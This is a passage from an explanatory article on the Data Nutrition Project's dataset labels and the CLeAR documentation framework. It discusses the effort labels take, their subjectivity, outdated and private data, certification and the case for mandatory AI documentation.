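Research papers are a better source for some of this information. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 papers about datasets with the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for machine-readable metadata. The average paper covered 64% of the fields. More than 90% of the papers described uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period or the method used to fill in missing values. These figures are approximate, because an AI model extracted the answers and people checked only 102 of the papers.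 Some datasets may also have had no missing values.

An author can therefore often take a dataset's intended uses from a paper, but will probably have to ask the publisher about collection and cleaning. Li and colleagues wrote to SLICE-3D's curators for this information. Asking works only if the curators reply and remember. Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, report in their 2024 review, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, that practitioners often forget details they didn't write down during development, and that reconstructing them later is slow and prone to error.

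Sometimes nobody recorded the information, as with skin tone in SLICE-3D. A label can mark the gap as "unknown", but the developer still has to find the answer or do without it.

### The work of filling in the form

Li and colleagues write that writing answers manually and having experts review them can take more resources than a label's author has. They don't say how many hours the SLICE-3D label took. Winecoff and Bogen cite early trials of another detailed dataset form, which took two to three hours to complete once people had gathered the information. The SLICE-3D label probably took longer, since two dermatologists also reviewed it over several sessions.

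The most useful answers on a label may also take the longest to write. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) mentions internal research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The research found that the sections on bias, risks and limitations were the most useful parts of a model's documentation and also the hardest and most time-consuming to write.

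The project's main response was the Label Maker, which arrived about two years late. It saves a label's author from building a web page by hand, but the author still has to do the research and make the judgements. The 2020 paper also described plans for an "ingestion engine" to streamline production and an interface for comparing datasets for a given use case. Li and colleagues mention neither. They compare datasets by reading two labels side by side, and they describe automation as an ongoing effort.

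AI could take over part of this work. In Arda and colleagues' study, an AI model drafted answers for every field, and human raters judged the drafts fully correct in 83% of their ratings. The study then compared 24 systems. The best used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The systems were weakest on long answers, which require combining details from across a paper, and Arda and colleagues call current systems "far from reliable" at this. A label's explanations of risk are long answers of this kind. A better model would help with them, but it still couldn't extract facts that the paper leaves out.

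Winecoff and Bogen note that some experts want people to write documentation by hand even when software could do it, because writing makes them think about ethical problems. The doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering might not have reconsidered how she built her datasets if software had answered the label's questions for her.

But busy practitioners may automate the work anyway, without telling anyone. Winecoff and Bogen recommend automating the facts that software can extract reliably, such as a dataset's size and distribution, and leaving interpretation to people. That division seems sensible for the label too.

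### Labels that depend on who writes them

Li and colleagues say that labeling is partly subjective, so labels may vary. Data x Direction makes the same criticism of the Label Maker. Neither reports the obvious test of having several people label the same dataset independently and comparing the results.

Arda and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. At least three people judged whether each AI-written answer matched the paper it came from. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.96 for answers about whether a dataset receives continual updates, but only 0.46 for those about how its makers had processed the data. Agreement was slightly below zero for answers about who published the dataset, because some raters took the publisher to be the website that hosts it, while others took it to be the venue of the paper or the authors'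 institution. Arda and colleagues blame this disagreement on how the publisher field was defined.

These people were only checking answers. Authors who write their own answers could well differ more, and they must also decide whether to mark a risk green or yellow.

An author's profession also affects what they prioritize. Winecoff and Bogen describe how, during the development of a documentation framework for healthcare data, machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts focused on the diagnoses and how the data was collected. Practitioners also misunderstand how bias can enter their work, and some have wrongly written that bias wasn't relevant.

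The project's standard questions reduce this variation by making every author cover the same topics. Expert review also helps, and for SLICE-3D it added clinical knowledge that a data scientist might lack. But Li and colleagues revised that label until they had addressed every comment, so the published version doesn't show where the reviewers initially disagreed. A developer might want to know that a "safe" rating was narrowly decided.

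### Datasets that change

The 2020 paper addresses the problem of changing data by putting a date on each label. It also says that much of a label's content stays valid as long as the use cases and the dataset's structure stay the same. Adding a column, for example, would change the structure.

The second answer is too optimistic. If a state changed how it counted COVID cases, for example, the columns in a table of state figures would look the same, but a model trained on them could treat a jump caused by the new method as a surge in infections. Chmielinski and colleagues concede elsewhere that some harms from fast-changing data, such as the COVID figures they were labelling, may emerge only later.

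Readers can see from a label's date that it may be outdated, but not what has changed in the dataset since. The 2024 CLeAR paper still says that making labels by hand is a poor fit for rapidly changing datasets, so the project does not consider the problem solved.

### Datasets that outsiders can't see

The project needed access to a dataset to label it, so it built its 2020 examples from open data. It was considering automated labelling as a way to cover private data later. By September 2024, it instead offered a paid service to help owners label proprietary datasets. Owners can also use the Label Maker, where they answer questions about a dataset without handing it over.

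Li and colleagues say an advantage of labels is that people can assess a dataset without seeing the raw data. This would be most valuable for private datasets, but readers also have to take the most on trust with those. By contrast, anyone who doubts the SLICE-3D label can download the images and count the cancers.

Dataset owners can have good reasons to withhold information. The Sovereign Bodies Institute keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. The CLeAR paper explains that the institute publishes only a short guide to the data's contents and reviews each request for more, out of respect for the families. The paper would let owners leave out personal information and trade secrets, within limits set by regulation. Those limits would be important because a company could abuse a trade-secret exemption to hide a flaw.

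### Description or statistics

By late 2025 the project had not restored the statistics it dropped in 2020, though it was working on summaries such as charts of how the data is distributed.

Chmielinski argues that data scientists can run the statistics themselves, but they can't do that for private data they have no access to. Including statistics would also make labels more consistent, since two authors who run the same calculation on the same data get the same number.

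Winecoff and Bogen caution that the facts easiest to extract automatically aren't always the most important, and that an error in an automated document can remain through every update. A few well-chosen figures, such as the cancer rate at each hospital for SLICE-3D, would probably help readers more than the full set of charts that software could produce.

It is less clear what the label should contain for text. Data x Direction suggests that the format works best for structured data and may not suit text or images. The labels for ISIC 2020, SLICE-3D and LAION-5B show that the format can at least handle images. Chmielinski said in The Product Experience interview that the project was discussing whether the label needed to expand for the huge text collections used to train language models.

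### Who vouches for a label?

Chmielinski told The Product Experience that the Data Nutrition Project is not a "certification body" and doesn't "validate all the things", and described the label as a tool for people who already want to do the right thing. Yet as of September 2024, the project offered on its website to help companies build a "certified" label, and Li and colleagues report that the project's team approved the SLICE-3D label before it became public.

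These statements may be compatible, since the project could check the labels it helps to make and leave the rest to their authors. But the project didn't define "certified" on its website or say what a reviewer would look at. In the site's question-and-answer section, it said that it was still refining how it validates labels and expected to share more "later this year". The same wording appeared on an earlier version of the site, probably from 2023, which offered workshops but no certification. The project therefore seems to have begun selling certified labels before it explained how it validates them.

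Charging for certified labels adds a conflict of interest, because the company paying wants a favourable label and the project needs the income. Published criteria or a reviewer chosen by neither side would make the certificate easier to trust.

In their 2020 paper, Chmielinski and colleagues anticipated the worst outcome, in which someone uses a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems. They wrote that this was impossible with the version they had then but might become possible later. They didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the project was writing the labels itself, together with its partners. The Label Maker removed that safeguard by letting publishers describe their own data.

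Nobody has documented a case of ethics-washing with a label, and the SLICE-3D label was more critical of image quality than the dataset's own documentation. But a dishonest or careless publisher could mislead readers without lying, because a label with a few mild warnings and a badge for ethical review could look more responsible than no label. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers documented ethical issues selectively. Winecoff and Bogen also found that some practitioners fear that writing down ethical concerns gives later users a false sense of security.

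### The CLeAR framework

In May 2024 the project set out what it had learned in the CLeAR framework, a set of principles for documenting datasets, models and whole AI systems. The 13 co-authors include researchers from IBM, Microsoft and Hugging Face who had worked on other kinds of documentation. Harvard's Shorenstein Center published it as a discussion paper, without formal review. According to the framework, good documentation is:

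- **comparable**, with a consistent format that lets readers set one dataset or model beside another
- **legible**, so that its intended audience can understand it
- **actionable**, with the right detail for that audience to make decisions
- **robust**, meaning that someone keeps it up to date

Chmielinski and colleagues spend much of the paper on how these aims conflict. A standard form makes datasets comparable but can leave out what matters most in one field. For example, documentation for speech recordings may need to list the speakers' dialects, which would make no sense for photographs. Legibility depends on the reader, since a data scientist may want performance figures that would confuse a consumer. More detail can support better decisions until the document becomes too long to use. Keeping the documentation current takes money and staff time that an organisation may prefer to spend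 elsewhere.

The framework doesn't provide a rule for settling these conflicts, and it leaves open how to balance comparability with usefulness. It gives clearer advice on timing, recommending that developers write documentation alongside the dataset or system, starting with the design, because they will remember more and can still fix what they find. When the SLICE-3D label was written, it was too late to record skin tone. The Label Maker doesn't prevent developers from starting early, but the label that Li and colleagues describe was for a finished dataset.

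Chmielinski later applied the four principles to the label in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, a webinar for the Open Source Initiative. The initiative's summary of the talk compares the label with two other documents.

| | Hugging Face data card | Google Gemini model card | Dataset Nutrition Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Standard format, but voluntary | Standard across Google's models, but a PDF is hard to compare | Standard layout, but may lose detail specific to a field |
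| Legible | Limited information, for technical readers | Suits ethics and safety specialists | Accessible to practitioners and researchers |
| Actionable | Licence and citation, but no guidance on use | Helps people plan safety tests; limited use to practitioners | Clear guidance on use and limitations |
| Robust | Attached to the dataset, but no dates or contacts | Has dates and contacts, but every update needs a new PDF | Has dates and contacts, but isn't attached to the dataset |

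Chmielinski has an interest in the label doing well, so the two weaknesses they admit are more informative than the praise. The more serious one may be that the label isn't attached to the dataset. Someone who downloads a dataset from a repository may never learn that it has a label on another website, and so may miss the label's warnings.

Croissant files avoid this problem because repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle support the format directly. Arda and colleagues criticise nutrition labels, datasheets and similar documents as laborious to write and hard to reuse at scale. A Croissant file could carry the basic facts and link to the label's explanations.

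### Should documentation be mandatory?

The CLeAR paper says that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. This goes well beyond the label, which is voluntary. The requirement would also cover small projects, since the paper argues that even a simple dataset can be badly biased.

Winecoff and Bogen's review of 37 documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies gives the proposal some support. They found that organisations typically neglect documentation unless a regulator or client requires it. The people who write it often gain little, because promotions depend more on building products and other teams get most of the benefit. A legal requirement would give employers a reason to set aside time for it.

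Evidence in the same review suggests that a law could produce many more documents without making them accurate. The review draws heavily on Heger and colleagues' 2022 study of how machine-learning practitioners document data. Those practitioners wrote documentation partly to avoid punishment for breaking company policy, and compliance generally motivated them more than ethics did. Some left questions blank rather than look for the answers. Other studies in the review found people copying text from earlier projects, including details that didn't apply. The CLeAR paper partly accepts this problem, and says that requirements are unlikely to succeed unless organisations also provide resources and support.

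That support is still uneven. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of responsible AI has grown, and more companies use documentation and similar tools, but practitioners often lack the training and backing to use them well. The review isn't fully independent of the CLeAR paper, because Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research co-wrote both, as well as the 2022 study.

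Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Winecoff and Bogen found no evaluation of the CLeAR framework, and for the 2018 and 2020 labels they found only demonstrations that someone could fill them in.

NeurIPS, the conference where the project presented its second-generation label, requires every dataset submitted in 2026 to come with a Croissant file that includes the responsible-AI fields. In a survey after the 2025 conference selected its dataset papers, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly over where to host the data and how to generate the Croissant file. This partial trial of compulsory documentation should show whether researchers can supply the missing answers when they have to, though someone would still need to check that the answers are true.
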